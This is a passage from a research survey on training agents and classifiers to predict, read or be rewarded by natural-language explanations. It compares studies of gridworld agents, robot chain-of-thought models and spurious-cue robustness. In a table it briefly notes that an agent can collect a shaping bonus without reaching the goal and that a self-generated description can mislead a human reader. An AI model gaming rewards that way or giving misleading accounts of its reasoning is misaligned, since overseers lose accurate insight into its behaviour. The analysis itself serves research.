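STRAT's text contains information that the agent cannot observe directly, including its exact position and subgoals derived from the hidden rules. This information might have helped in any format. *Accelerating Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State-Space World Models* (2025) trained a network to reconstruct such privileged state as numbers, without language, and reports that this gave the encoder a stronger training signal than reconstructing images. Nasir and colleagues did not train agents to predict the same 24 slots as numerical labels, so their results can't separate the effect of the sentences from the effect of the privileged information they contain.

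The study's only baseline was PPO, so it also doesn't show how a task-agnostic loss would compare. Such a loss can produce the same signs of a healthy network. *Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations* (2026) added a penalty that pushes representations to spread out evenly in all directions. The penalty uses no information about the task, yet across ten Atari games it kept the rank higher, reduced the share of dormant units and improved reward.

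The direction of causation is also unclear. Nasir and colleagues note that dimensionality rises when a run learns to complete its task. On the medium tasks, STRAT often succeeded where PPO failed, so a difference in rank there could be a result of success rather than its cause. A fairer comparison would use the easy tasks, where both methods succeed, and the hardest ones, where both fail. The same problem arises in *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Its method reached a high rank early in training on the game Breakout, while an ordinary agent took about 40 million steps to rise from 107 to 119 of 128 dimensions. The method's lead in score was also largest during this period, but the paper states that this does not establish causality.

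A high rank is not good in itself, because a network with random weights can spread its representations widely without having learned anything. In *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (2026), which studied simulated robots, the network that estimates the return had its highest effective rank before any training in 204 of 234 runs. Nasir's measurements of the target's readability are therefore better evidence of what the agents learned than the rank measurements are.

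### Changing the representation to see whether behaviour follows

To find out whether a policy uses a feature, researchers can edit the feature inside the network and watch what the agent does. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, did this with an agent that had learned the puzzle game Sokoban from reward alone. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets. Probes could read from the network's activations for each square whether the agent would step onto that square later, and from which side. Bush and colleagues then changed these activations:

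g′ = g + w_k

Here g is the vector of 32 activations for one square, and w_k is the vector the probe uses to recognise class k, such as "the agent will never step here". In levels with a short and a long path, the researchers added the vector for "never" along the short path and the vector for the right direction at the start of the long one. The agent then solved the level by the long path in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer they edited. Because any large disturbance may change an agent's behaviour, they also tested random vectors of similar size, and with these the agent took the long path in 28% to 34% of cases. Edits meant to redirect a box worked 56% to 81% of the time, compared with 4% to 32% for random vectors.

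*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) provides the closest test of an auxiliary loss. An agent and its environment produce a string of symbols, and chance decides at each step which of them picks the next one. In one version the symbols are 0 and 1, and the agent earns a reward if the final string has an even number of 1s. To choose well, the agent has to track whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. An auxiliary loss can use correct labels to train the agent to predict this hidden state, much as explanation prediction uses sentences.

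Allchin edited the representation in the direction that a probe associated with a different state, then checked whether the agent switched to the right action for that state. In seven policies that had learned to represent the state through an auxiliary loss, the agent switched in 32% to 68% of cases, compared with 0% to 21% for random edits of the same size. Information that a network learns through an auxiliary loss can therefore guide the policy.

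Agents trained on reward alone gave mixed results. In a task where the string had to end in 101, probes could read the state, but edits produced the predicted action in 4% to 47% of cases across five training runs. Two of the runs were no better than random edits, though those two policies may still have used the state through a direction that the probe had not found. In a similar task, the state was easy to read, but the agent earned only 41% of the best achievable reward.

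Allchin's experiments also include comparisons that STRAT lacks. Some tasks required the string to form a binary number divisible by k, so the agent had to track one of k remainders. State labels raised its reward by 0.03 of the optimum with k = 3 and by 0.43 with k = 11. The labels helped most where training on reward alone was failing, which matches the pattern in Lampinen's tasks. A loss without labels could also help if the observations contained the necessary information. With k = 5, Allchin added a signal that revealed the state 10% of the time. Agents that only received the signal reached 0.90 of the optimum, and training them to predict it raised this only to 0.93. But on strings longer than any in training, predicting the signal raised their score from 0.61 to 0.80.

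Some architectures force an agent to use the features that people want it to use. In *LICORICE* (2024), the network first predicts named concepts, and the policy acts on those predictions, so changing "door open" to "door closed" can change the action directly. *Prism* (2026) uses a similar design in an agent that plays Go, but its concepts do not come from explanations. Replacing the concept changed the agent's move in 69.4% of 2,500 interventions. The most common concept, active in 33.0% of positions, mattered less than one active in 15.4%. Replacing the more common concept's moves with random ones lowered the win rate by 9.4 percentage points, compared with 48.2 points for the other.

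Explanation prediction has no such bottleneck, so its effect on the policy has to be tested. The deconfounded test showed that the sentences change which feature the agents use, but it did not show whether the policy head uses the same directions in the representation as the explanation head. To find out, researchers could take agents trained on shape explanations and edit the representation so that a different object appears to have the unique shape. If the policy uses what the explanations added, the agent should walk to that object, and a similar edit to colour should have much less effect. The opposite should hold for agents trained on colour explanations. Researchers could also erase shape from the representation, using the method of *Amnesic Probing* (2020), and compare the drop in performance with the drop from erasing the same number of random directions.

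The answer would also affect how far people can trust an agent's sentences. Nasir and colleagues describe STRAT's output as a readable account of what the agent believes at every step, but an accurate sentence about the agent's position shows only that the network encodes the position, not that the policy used it. In *Why2Speak* (2026), reinforcement learning raised the share of models' stated reasons for their decisions that matched the correct label from 37.8% to as much as 47.4%, but the paper notes that a match does not establish that the reason reflects the computation behind the decision.

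## Should the agent predict the explanation, read it, or be rewarded by it?

In the experiments of Lampinen and colleagues, predicting explanations helped agents and reading them did not. Agents that did both learned less well than agents that only predicted. Robot policies that learn by imitation complicate this picture. For them, predicting text as a separate auxiliary task brought only a small gain, while policies that could also use the text when learning to act gained much more. Other researchers have turned explanations into extra reward or replaced sentences with marked regions of the image. These methods differ in what they require when the trained agent acts, and each can be bypassed in its own way:

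| Use of the explanation | Required at test time | How the agent can bypass it |
|---|---|---|
| Predict it with a separate head | Nothing | The policy relies on other features than the explanation head does |
| Read it as input | The explanation, unless training often left it out | The policy ignores the text, or a prediction head copies it |
| Decide through it | A description that the system generates itself | The description works for the system but misleads a human reader |
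| Earn reward for matching it | Nothing | The agent collects the bonus without reaching the goal |
| Mark what matters and vary the rest | Nothing | The policy uses a wrong feature inside the marked region |

In Hase and Bansal's division of explanations into targets, inputs and priors, the first row is a target and the second an input.

### Why reading did not help

Lampinen and colleagues fed explanations into the network as an extra observation, with three training runs per condition. Agents that only read the explanations did no better than agents without them, even though the text named the features, such as shape and texture, that agents had trouble learning from pixels.

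But the agents knew no English. To an untrained network, "striped" is an arbitrary pattern of numbers, and only the reward could teach the agent to use it. The agent would also have to learn to compare the words it read at different objects. Until then, ignoring the text doesn't reduce its reward. It can't ignore a prediction target, because every wrong word it predicts raises the loss. Lampinen and colleagues think this is probably why explanations worked as targets but not as inputs. Reward explanations are also less useful as inputs because they arrive after the choice they describe.

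Reading the explanations did harm when the agents also had to predict them. Lampinen and colleagues presume that these agents copied the text from input to output. If "striped" is already in the input, the explanation head can output it without using the image, so the loss no longer pushes the visual encoder to represent stripes.

Showing the agent each explanation one step after it has tried to predict it could prevent copying. Language models learn this way, since each word becomes an input only after the model has predicted it. Lampinen and colleagues suggested the idea but did not test it. Their negative result applies only to agents that have to learn the language from scratch. A pretrained language model can immediately use reflections placed in its context, because it has already learned what the words mean.

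### Deciding through a description

An agent cannot ignore a text if its decision has to pass through it. Andreas, Klein and Levine (2017), in *Learning with Latent Language*, built image classifiers on this principle. In each task, the classifier sees four images of the same concept, such as a blue shape near a yellow triangle, and has to judge whether a fifth image also shows it. One network estimates the probability that an image x fits a description w:

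f(x; w) = σ( enc(w) · rep(x) )

Here rep(x) is a vector computed from the image, enc(w) is a vector computed from the description, and σ converts their dot product into a probability. A second network proposes descriptions of the four examples. Both networks learn from tasks that come with correct descriptions. On a new task, the system generates ten descriptions, keeps the one that best fits the four examples, and uses it to judge the fifth image. Nobody has to supply text at test time, but the judgement depends entirely on a description the system generated.

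This system was right on 70% of test tasks, where guessing gives 50%. A classifier that compared the image vectors directly reached 64%, and adding an auxiliary loss for predicting the descriptions left it at 64%. In a second experiment, the models had to infer a rule from five edited words and apply it to a sixth. The model that decided through a description reached 76%, compared with 62% for direct comparison and 59% for direct comparison with the auxiliary loss.

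Andreas and colleagues also tried the method in reinforcement learning. In their treasure hunts, the treasure lies at a fixed offset from some landmark, and the agent knows neither the landmark nor the offset. The agent first learned to follow human-written descriptions of such places by imitating an expert. On a new task, it generated 100 descriptions, tried each for about ten episodes, kept the one that earned the most and then fine-tuned its policy. It soon earned more than an agent that used a learned vector for each task instead of a sentence. Descriptions helped because nearly every one leads to purposeful behaviour, such as walking to a spot near a landmark and digging, which random changes to a network's weights rarely produce.

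For images, however, Mu, Liang and Goodman (2019), in *Shaping Visual Representations with Language for Few-Shot Classification*, found that the detour through a sentence was unnecessary. Their model averages the vectors of the example images and compares new images with that average. During training, a small recurrent network must also generate the description from the average, as an auxiliary task. After training, they discard this network. They compared the methods on the shape task and on photographs of birds, for which crowdworkers had written descriptions:

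| Method | Shapes | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| No language | 60.6% | 58.0% |
| Decision through a description | 66.6% | 54.0% |
| Description as an auxiliary loss | 67.3% | 61.2% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about one percentage point, so the two uses of language did equally well on shapes. On birds, deciding through a description was worse than using no language. The generated descriptions sometimes got the colour of the bird or its beak wrong, and these mistakes directly affect the decision. A classifier trained with an auxiliary loss never uses the generated sentence, so mistakes in it do not directly affect the decision. Training with this loss also took little text, since 20 descriptions per species were enough for most of the gain.

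Mu and colleagues found that the auxiliary loss had not helped in the earlier study because of the network's architecture. In the version that Andreas and colleagues tested, one encoder processed the example images and another processed the new image, but only the first learned to predict descriptions. The second received no help from language and overfitted. An auxiliary loss can improve a decision only by training parts of the network that are also used to make that decision.

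Deciding through a description also gives people less insight than one might expect. The descriptions in the 2017 study rarely matched the correct ones, even when the classification was right. Sometimes a partly correct description was enough to classify correctly, for instance because mentioning a circle ruled out the wrong images.

### Which part of reasoning helps a robot?

Robot researchers have since combined prediction and reading in vision-language-action models, which are networks pretrained on images and text and then trained to imitate recorded robot movements. These models output movements as a sequence of tokens, just as they output words. In embodied chain-of-thought reasoning, the model first writes out a plan, the current subtask, the next movement and the coordinates of objects, and then outputs the action. Each word it writes becomes input for the next step, so the model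 predicts an explanation and then reads it. This is close to the arrangement that Lampinen and colleagues left untested.

Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, asked why this helps. It might improve the model's representation, offer an easier path to learning the right actions, or simply give the model more computation before it acts. They trained several variants on the same demonstrations and measured success in simulation and, for four of the variants, on a real robot:

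| Variant | What the model learns | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | To act from the image | 67.4% | 50.5% |
| Full reasoning | To write the text, then act | 76.6% | 77.5% |
| Dropout | The same, but some examples omit the text | 76.4% | 60.4% |
| Pre-training | First only to write the text, later only to act | 72.8% | 69.4% |
| Scaffolding | To act with the text in view, but not to write it; some examples omit the text | 70.3% | not tested |
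| Co-training | To write the text in half of the examples and to act in the other half | 69.3% | not tested |
| Empty tokens | To act after 100 to 300 meaningless tokens | 63.4% to 63.9% | not tested |

Only the full-reasoning model writes text at test time. This makes it slow, at 1 to 1.2 actions per second even on faster hardware, compared with 3 to 4 for models that act directly.

The simulated tasks come from LIBERO-90, a set of 90 household tasks such as putting a bowl in a drawer. The average covers the standard tasks, a version with randomised object positions, and a version that also has distracting objects. On the standard tasks alone, full reasoning reached 90.8%, dropout 89.4%, pre-training 87.1%, co-training 84.2% and the standard model 82.0%. The real-robot tasks are based on earlier tests with BridgeData V2, a large collection of recordings of robots manipulating objects, and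 include unfamiliar objects and positions.

Empty tokens made the policy worse, so extra computation does not explain the benefit of reasoning. The other variants differ mainly in whether the model has to predict the text and whether it can use the text when it learns to act. Prediction alone (co-training) added 1.9 percentage points to the standard model's score, and reading alone (scaffolding) added 2.9. If the two effects were independent, a model that did both would gain about 4.8 points, but the dropout model, which did both, gained 9.0. Prediction and reading therefore seem to reinforce each other, although the comparison is imperfect because half of the co-training examples contained no actions.

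The simulated scores have standard errors of about 0.4 points over 13,500 episodes per policy. Chance differences between episodes would alone produce errors of this size, so they don't include variation between training runs. A second run might change the order of co-training and scaffolding, which are only one point apart. In about 111 real-robot trials per policy, pre-training beat the standard model by 18.9 points, nearly three standard errors. Dropout beat it by 9.9 points, or 1.5 standard errors, which could be luck.

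Dropout may have done better in simulation because the 90 tasks vary little. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model could memorise the reasoning for each task and no longer needed to write it down. In the more varied real-world tests, writing out the reasoning still helped. Without it, the dropout model more often picked up the wrong object or hit an obstacle. When the target stood on a raised platform, the model with full reasoning succeeded in 58.3% of trials, the pre-trained model in 33.3%, the dropout model in 25.0% and the standard model in 8.3%. The robot sometimes succeeded even when the written reasoning contained false details, so the model did not depend on every part of what it wrote.

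### What this means for a separate explanation head

Co-training is the variant most similar to how Lampinen's agents predicted explanations, and it brought the smallest gain. Chen and colleagues think the two tasks ended up using largely separate parameters. They think the model learned a poor way of getting from images to actions before it learned good features for writing the text, and training did not shift the actions to the better features. Pre-training avoids this because the whole network first learns to write the text, so action training has to adjust parameters that already encode the relevant features. Action training may damage some of those features, but Chen and colleagues consider this less important than getting the actions to depend on them.

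With dropout, the dependence arises differently because the action tokens follow the text in the same sequence, so the model computes the action partly from the text's representation. Chen and colleagues offer these accounts as conjectures, since they did not look inside the networks. Their explanation agrees with the finding about the two image encoders, where an auxiliary loss did not help the part of the decision it did not reach.

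A separate head may have worked so well in the odd-one-out rooms because Lampinen's policy head and explanation head shared one small representation, computed from the same observation. The robot model had about a billion parameters, which left it more room to solve the two tasks separately. Timing may also have mattered. Lampinen's agents initially learned very little from the reward and had largely learned the explanations before their policy settled, so their training resembled pre-training. The robot model, by contrast, received correct actions from the start. But timing cannot be the whole answer, because Lampinen's 2023 imitation-learning agents also did, and they still benefited from explanation prediction.

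The case for a separate head is therefore strongest for small networks that learn from scratch. For a large pretrained model, researchers have good reason to train on explanations first or to let the action depend on them during training. Chen and colleagues suggest that co-training might improve with much more reasoning data, because the model would then have to share more parameters between the tasks.

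A later study at much larger scale supports using text in training but not at test time. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) used 978,743 recorded robot trajectories with automatically generated reasoning. Writing the text before every action did not scale reliably, because errors in the text carried over into the action. The final model therefore trains with dropout and acts without text. It succeeded in 86.9% of trials on a version of LIBERO with changed cameras, lighting and layouts.

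The study also found that text can do harm as a prediction target. Automatic labels are noisy, and the labelled position of an object may jump between two almost identical images, so the model has to learn different outputs for the same scene. Copying was a problem here too. The model was also trained to predict actions, and the researchers had to hide the tokens for that task from the module that controls the robot so that it couldn't simply copy them.

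More text is not always better. *Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning* (2026) reports that training models on reasoning that helped predict successful actions led to a 28% gain in manipulation success over models that reasoned about everything available. According to *DeepThinkVLA* (2025), reasoning text that is not aligned with the robot's actions either does harm or does not help.

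### Turning the explanation into reward

Explanations can also change the reward instead of the network's inputs or outputs. Das, Chernova and Kim (2023) tried this in *State2Explanation* with the board game Connect 4 and with Lunar Lander, where the player fires engines to land a spacecraft gently. One of their explanations is "Play column 4 because it provides center dominance".

They first collected moves from an expert agent and labelled them with rules that recognise concepts such as blocking the opponent's win. Each combination of concepts had one fixed sentence, which made nine sentences for Connect 4 and thirteen for Lunar Lander. They then trained a network to place moves and sentences in the same vector space:

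L = (1/N) Σ_i ( ‖s_i − e_i‖ − y_i )²

Here s_i is the vector for a move, computed from the situations before and after it, and e_i is the vector for a sentence. The label y_i is 0 if the move and sentence match and 1 if they do not. A distance of 0.2 between the vectors adds 0.04 to the loss for a matching pair and 0.64 for a mismatched one. Training moves matching pairs together and pushes mismatched pairs about one unit apart.

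When a new agent learns the game, the system finds the sentence closest to each of its moves and looks up a bonus for the concepts in it. Moves with no particular strategic value earn no bonus. The network determines when the agent gets a bonus, but not its size. Das and colleagues found the bonus sizes for Connect 4 by trying different values and took those for Lunar Lander from the game's existing reward function.

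In Connect 4, the agent reached a similar win rate with about 200,000 fewer training samples than one rewarded only for the outcome of the game. The system retrieved the wrong explanation 13.9% of the time, but the agent still learned almost as fast as one given bonuses based directly on the rules. In Lunar Lander, retrieval was almost perfect, and the agent did about as well as one trained with the game's standard reward function. The concepts came from that function, so this result shows that retrieval can reproduce a good reward, but not that explanations can improve on it.

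Language plays a small part in this method, since the agent never receives a sentence and a nine-category classifier could assign the same bonuses. However, in a study of 75 people, those who saw these explanations alongside an expert's Connect 4 moves improved more than those who saw only the moves or the moves with their estimated values.

Extra reward helps with credit assignment because the agent can learn that a move was good before the game ends. It helps much less with underspecification. In Lampinen's confounded room, a bonus for choosing the object with the unique shape would arrive exactly when the ordinary reward does, so it would favour shape no more than colour. The word "triangle" can distinguish shape from colour, but that information is lost when the explanation is reduced to a single number.

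A bonus can also change the goal. An agent may learn to build rows of three because they pay, even when another move would win sooner. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that a bonus leaves the best policy unchanged if it has the form

F(s, s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ is any score for situations, s is the situation before the action and s′ the one after it. An agent that reaches a good position and then gives it up has to pay the bonus back. A fixed payment for each type of explanation does not generally have this form, so the guarantee does not apply.

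The same kind of matching can shape the representation without changing the reward. In *CAREL*, Saghafian, Izadi and colleagues (2024) trained agents in gridworlds to follow instructions such as "go to the red box", and added a contrastive loss that pairs each episode with its instruction. They report that agents learned from fewer samples and generalised better. The loss uses only successful episodes, since an instruction does not describe what happened when the agent failed to follow it. Explanations of mistakes would not have this limitation. The CAREL agents still need an instruction at test time, because it sets their task.

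### Marking what matters in the image

People can also indicate what matters by pointing. In *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and colleagues, 2020), a trainer judges an agent's actions as good or bad and draws boxes around the relevant parts of the image. The method, EXPAND, blurs everything outside the boxes to different degrees and trains the agent to treat the blurred images like the original. In a driving game, the trainer might box the lanes and nearby cars so that EXPAND blurs the scenery.

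The agent learns a function Q(s, a), which estimates the return after action a in situation s, and usually chooses the action with the highest value. If the trainer calls an action good, one loss raises its value to that of the best action. If the trainer calls it bad, the loss pushes its value below that of the next-best action. EXPAND applies this loss to the original and the blurred images and adds another that penalises any difference between them:

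L_I = (1/g) Σ_i (1/|A|) Σ_a | Q(s, a) − Q(f_i(s), a) |

Here f_i(s) is one of g blurred versions of the image, and |A| is the number of possible actions. If blurring the scenery changes the value of turning left, the loss rises, and the network can lower it only by depending less on the scenery. Masked IRL, the robot method that adds noise to irrelevant quantities, uses the same principle, but EXPAND does not need a list of named quantities.

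Guan and colleagues tested EXPAND on a gridworld taxi task and four Atari games, with five training runs each. To keep the feedback consistent, trained agents supplied good-or-bad judgements and programs marked the relevant regions. In the taxi task and Pong, EXPAND came close to the best possible play with 35% fewer samples. In the driving game Enduro, it consistently scored above 60 after 80,000 samples, while an earlier method that used only good-or-bad judgements needed 120,000. In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, adding marked regions was no better than using judgements alone.

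Whether the boxes helped depended on how training used them. Guan and colleagues also trained agents to make their own attention maps match the boxes, which had worked in supervised learning. These agents did not learn a usable policy in any of the five tasks, perhaps because the attention objective conflicted with the search for reward. Blurring or cropping images without regard to the boxes did not help either, and sometimes made the agents worse.

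In a smaller test on Enduro, human trainers gave the feedback, with at most 30 minutes of interaction and three training runs per method. They gave an average of 2,026 judgements when they also marked regions and 2,405 when they did not. Marking therefore took little time, partly because software detected and tracked the objects, so the trainers could just deselect the irrelevant ones. EXPAND again clearly outperformed training on judgements alone.

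### What a sentence can convey and a box cannot

A box shows where to look, but not which property of the object matters. In the confounded room, the target's colour, shape and texture occupy the same pixels, so a box around the target would leave all three intact. In the ordinary odd-one-out task, the agent needs to compare all four objects, so a trainer would have to box them all. The blur would then remove only the floor and walls, which were not the problem. A sentence such as "correct because it is uniquely striped" specifies both the property and the relation. It can also refer to things outside the current image, such as an object the agent saw earlier or the result of its last experiment.

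Boxes can single out one of several identical cars, or an object with no convenient name, without requiring the agent to learn any vocabulary. Unlike explanation prediction, they also discourage the agent from using irrelevant features, because everything outside the boxes varies.

This difference could matter in CoinRun, where an explanation head could learn to name the coin from the wall beside it. If a trainer marked the coin, EXPAND would alter the wall and leave the coin unchanged, so the coin would no longer always appear beside the same-looking wall. Blurring might not be enough, because a large blurred wall is still recognisable. Guan and colleagues suggest manipulating objects instead, which in CoinRun could mean removing the wall from some images.

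## Which explanations help, and when do they fail?

Explanations helped Lampinen's agents only if they described the room the agent was in. In the task with the magic wand, they also had to fit what the agent had just done. Training classifiers on written explanations has rarely raised their accuracy on ordinary test questions, but it can stop them from relying on a misleading cue. In some settings it makes them worse.

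### Sentences about the wrong object or the wrong room

To test whether relevance matters, Lampinen and colleagues had some agents predict sentences that fitted the room but not the agent's behaviour. On about 10% of steps, the simulator picked the target at random from all the explanations that could occur in the current room. An agent next to a red triangle might have to predict a description of the blue square behind it. Other agents had to predict templates filled with random properties, which might match nothing in the room. Each kind of agent had three training runs.

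In the basic 2D task, agents given sentences that matched only the room eventually did almost as well as agents given full explanations, but they learned much more slowly. Agents given random sentences did no better than agents given no explanations. In the wand task, only the agents given full explanations learned anything, even on the easy levels.

The random sentences also test whether the content of explanations matters. An additional output can help a network just by making accidental details of the training data harder to fit, an effect called regularisation. The random sentences used the same templates and vocabulary as the real explanations, so they should have helped too if producing structured text were enough.

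Information theory gives a reason for this ranking. A better representation can lower the average loss on a word by at most the mutual information between the word and what the agent has observed:

I(word; observations) = H(word) − H(word | observations)

H(word) is the average loss of a head that uses only word frequencies, and H(word | observations) is the loss of a head that uses all the agent's observations. For a random sentence the two are equal, so nothing the encoder learns can improve the prediction. For a full explanation in the 2D room, H(word) for the colour word is about 2.9, and a good representation can reduce the loss to zero. If the room has two red and two blue objects and the sentence describes one of the four at random, a head with access to the whole room can still only give each colour a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. Encoding colour then lowers the loss by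 about 2.2 instead of 2.9, so the network still learns a good deal about colour from the sentence. The sentences also appeared on a different schedule from the full explanations, which may explain part of the slower learning.

In the wand task, a full reward explanation arrives just after an experiment, when the network has enough information to infer which dimension matters. A sentence that names the dimension at a random moment may arrive before the agent has tested anything, when the head can do no better than chance among three possibilities. This probably explains why such sentences did not help here.

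### Properties, reasons or both

Lampinen and colleagues usually trained agents on both property explanations and reward explanations. They also trained agents on only one type, with two runs for each:

| Sentences the agent predicts | Basic 2D task | 3D task | Wand task, hard levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both types | Learns fastest | Learns | Learns |
| Properties only | Learns more slowly | Learns about as well as with both | Learns nothing |
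| Reward explanations only | Learns more slowly | Learns less well, but better than with none | Learns in part |
| None | Learns in part | Stays near chance | Learns nothing |

Lampinen and colleagues think property explanations helped more than reward explanations in 3D because of when each is given. To succeed in 3D, the agent has to remember objects that are out of view. A property explanation comes while the agent is facing an object, so predicting it trains the network to store that object's features in a readable form. A reward explanation comes after the agent has chosen, too late to show it what it should have remembered.

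Property explanations in the wand task name colours, shapes and textures without indicating which dimension earns the reward. Reward explanations identify that dimension and connect the experiment to its result. With two runs per condition, small differences in learning speed are weak evidence, but the difference between learning and not learning in the wand task is large. The more useful type of explanation supplied what the agent was missing, whether a memory of the objects or the meaning of an experiment.

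### Tasks that are too easy or too hard

In the reduced versions of the 2D task, explanations brought no advantage when only easy features mattered. How much they helped depended on both the number of possible dimensions and the difficulty of each.

The benefit also disappears if a task is so hard that the agent never receives a reward, as in the hardest of Nasir's gridworld tasks. Explanation prediction therefore seems most useful when the agent sometimes succeeds but doesn't learn what caused the success.

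### Explanations for an agent without a representation

An early study with little to show for explanations used an agent that had no neural network. Tulli, Wallkötter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Explanations and Demonstrations*, trained agents to play Papi's Minicomputer, a two-player game that introduces children to arithmetic. Each agent kept a table with one value Q(s, a) for every situation s and action a, and updated it after each example:

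Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + 0.8 · [ r + 0.99 · max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next situation, and the maximum is over the actions b available there.

Its opponent, which planned three moves ahead, was also the teacher. An explanation compared the teacher's move with up to three alternatives. In words, it might be, "I am making this move for 5 points, because that other move would earn 2 points fewer." The agent received the explanation as numbers, calculated that the other move was worth 3 points, and updated the table as if it had made that move itself.

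Tulli and colleagues compared agents that learned only from their own play with agents that also received demonstrations, explanations or both. They ran each kind 100 times, and every agent saw 100,000 examples. Agents with explanations needed the fewest examples to win most of their games, but combining explanations with demonstrations brought no improvement. They concluded that the data overall did not confirm their hypothesis. The game left little room for improvement, since the learners began to beat the teacher within 250 examples.

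Lampinen and colleagues describe this as a study that found no benefit, and suggest that the explanations did not relate to the abstract structure of the task. Another likely reason is that the agent stores its values in a table. Explaining one move changes only the value of that move in that situation, because the table has no shared representation through which the explanation could improve how the agent handles similar situations. The explanation is just another example, so the result is little evidence about explanation prediction in neural networks.

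### Language tasks where accuracy did not rise

The negative results from language classifiers are harder to dismiss, because these models do have a representation that explanations could shape. Hase and Bansal reviewed this work in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* and sorted the methods by the role the explanation plays. They describe learning as a search for the parameters θ that are most probable given the inputs X and the labels Y:

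p(θ | X, Y) ∝ p(Y | X, θ) · p(θ)

An explanation can be used as a target, an input, or a prior, and the same information can often serve in any of these roles. As a target, it becomes part of the output, Y, so the model has to produce it. As an input, it becomes part of X. As a prior, it changes p(θ), the plausibility assigned to each set of parameters before training. For example, a researcher can turn "the punctuation doesn't matter" into a penalty on parameters that give weight to punctuation.

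Hase and Bansal cite four studies that used natural-language explanations as targets, none of which found an improvement in task performance. They call it "surprising and possibly concerning" that a model could learn to write coherent explanations without getting better at the task. They therefore recommend using explanations as inputs, whereas Lampinen's agents, which had no prior knowledge of language, benefited from explanations as targets.

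To find out when explanations help as inputs, Hase and Bansal invented a counting task. Each example is a sequence of 20 numbers, which might begin 962, 1, 80, 80, 34, 40. The number 962 is an index that stands for two pairs of numbers, (80, 40) and (17, 27). The 1 after it selects the first pair, so the label depends on whether the sequence contains more 80s than 40s. A 2 would mean comparing 17s with 27s. The explanation lists the index and both pairs.

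There were 500 indices and only ten training examples for each, so a model without explanations had little chance to learn what each index stands for. It reached about 62%. Another model could look up explanations from the training set:

p(y | x) = Σ_e p(y | x, e) · p(e | x)

The term p(e | x) is the weight that a retrieval network gives to explanation e for the sequence x, and p(y | x, e) is the classifier's prediction given both x and e. The sum covers the explanations with the highest weights. This model reached about 98% with 5,000 training examples, while a model without explanations reached 87% with 50,000.

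On three existing datasets, the same method brought no statistically significant gain, with effects ranging from −0.35 to +0.63 percentage points. The task in one of them, e-SNLI, is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the task in the other two is to identify how two things in a sentence are related. Doubling the training data for one of the relation datasets from 5,000 to 10,000 examples raised accuracy by 1.28 points.

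From the counting task, Hase and Bansal derived six preconditions:

1. The explanation helps the model infer something that is hard to infer from the input alone.
2. An easily computed feature, such as the index, links new examples to the right explanations.
3. An explanation of one example is relevant to others.
4. The model knows, or can learn, how to interpret explanations.
5. The classifier is already fairly good before the retrieval network starts to learn.
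6. The retrieval network is already fairly good before the classifier starts to learn.

They suspect that the real datasets violate at least one of these conditions, but could not determine which. Removing the index from the sequences reduced accuracy from 98.6% to 54.7%, which shows how much a single condition can matter.

The second, fifth and sixth conditions concern retrieval and do not apply to agents that predict explanations. The first applies to both retrieval and prediction, and it fits Lampinen's results well, since explanations helped most with features that agents rarely learned from reward.

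### Robustness to misleading cues

Ordinary accuracy may be the wrong measure, because a model that relies on a misleading cue still scores well if the cue predicts the label in both the training and the test data. Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, therefore created training sets with a cue that was absent or uninformative in the test set. For example, they selected 1,000 training examples so that all those labeled positive were long and all those labeled negative were short. Other cues were the tense of the first verb, whether the first noun was plural, and which of two automatically generated clusters the text belonged to.

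They fine-tuned GPT-3, a language model from 2020, either to output the label alone or to write an explanation and then the label. People had written the explanations used for training. The four datasets ask which of two sentences makes more sense (ComVE), whether a claim is true (CREAK), whether one sentence follows from another (e-SNLI) and whether a post is offensive (SBIC):

| Dataset | No cue, label only | No cue, with explanations | Misleading cue, label only | Misleading cue, with explanations |
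|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComVE | 97.0% | 95.6% | 91.9% | 91.7% |
| CREAK | 84.2% | 85.0% | 69.1% | 79.1% |
| e-SNLI | 91.6% | 89.2% | 71.4% | 84.4% |
| SBIC | 79.0% | 75.0% | 67.9% | 70.4% |

Explanations lowered accuracy on three of the four datasets when there was no cue, but when there was one, they raised it by 10 points on CREAK and 13 on e-SNLI. The average correlation between the cue and the model's answers fell from 0.384 to 0.167. Explanations helped most where the model would otherwise have relied heavily on the cue. In a test with one cue on e-SNLI, they became worthwhile only when the correlation between cue and label exceeded about 0.8.

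This matches the results in the odd-one-out rooms, where explanations made no difference when the easy features were enough and a large difference when those features misled the agent. However, Ludan's model writes the explanation before the answer, so the answer can depend on the text, whereas Lampinen's agents choose without reading any text.

Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested an arrangement closer to Lampinen's, in which the model gives its answer first and then its reasons. They trained more than 700 models from six pretrained networks with 140 to 774 million parameters. They measured robustness with questions on which common shortcuts fail. In the SNLI dataset, for instance, the word "sleeping" often appears when two sentences contradict each other, so they tested the models on examples where such words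 point to the wrong answer.

Reasons made several of the models more robust on this task when there were few training examples. With more examples, up to 100,000, they reduced robustness on some tests for every model except the larger version of BART. Results for the two T5 models were mixed. On a second task, everyday questions with five possible answers, the gains on hard questions were mostly no larger than the statistical error. Larger models generally benefited more than smaller ones in the same family.

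Ludan's positive results came from training sets of only 1,000 examples, which is in the range where Ross and colleagues also found some benefit. Neither study establishes why reasons did harm with more data, but that harm means a gain in a small experiment may not hold in a larger one.

### Shuffled reasons and reasons against

Both studies also tested explanations that did not belong to their examples. When Ross and colleagues shuffled the reasons among 1,000 training examples, the larger BART network's accuracy on hard questions was 2.5 points lower than with training on labels alone (standard error 1.6). The correct reasons had raised it by 2.0 points (standard error 0.9). Shuffled reasons were also worse than none on most of the other tests, which is evidence that the benefit did not come from regularisation.

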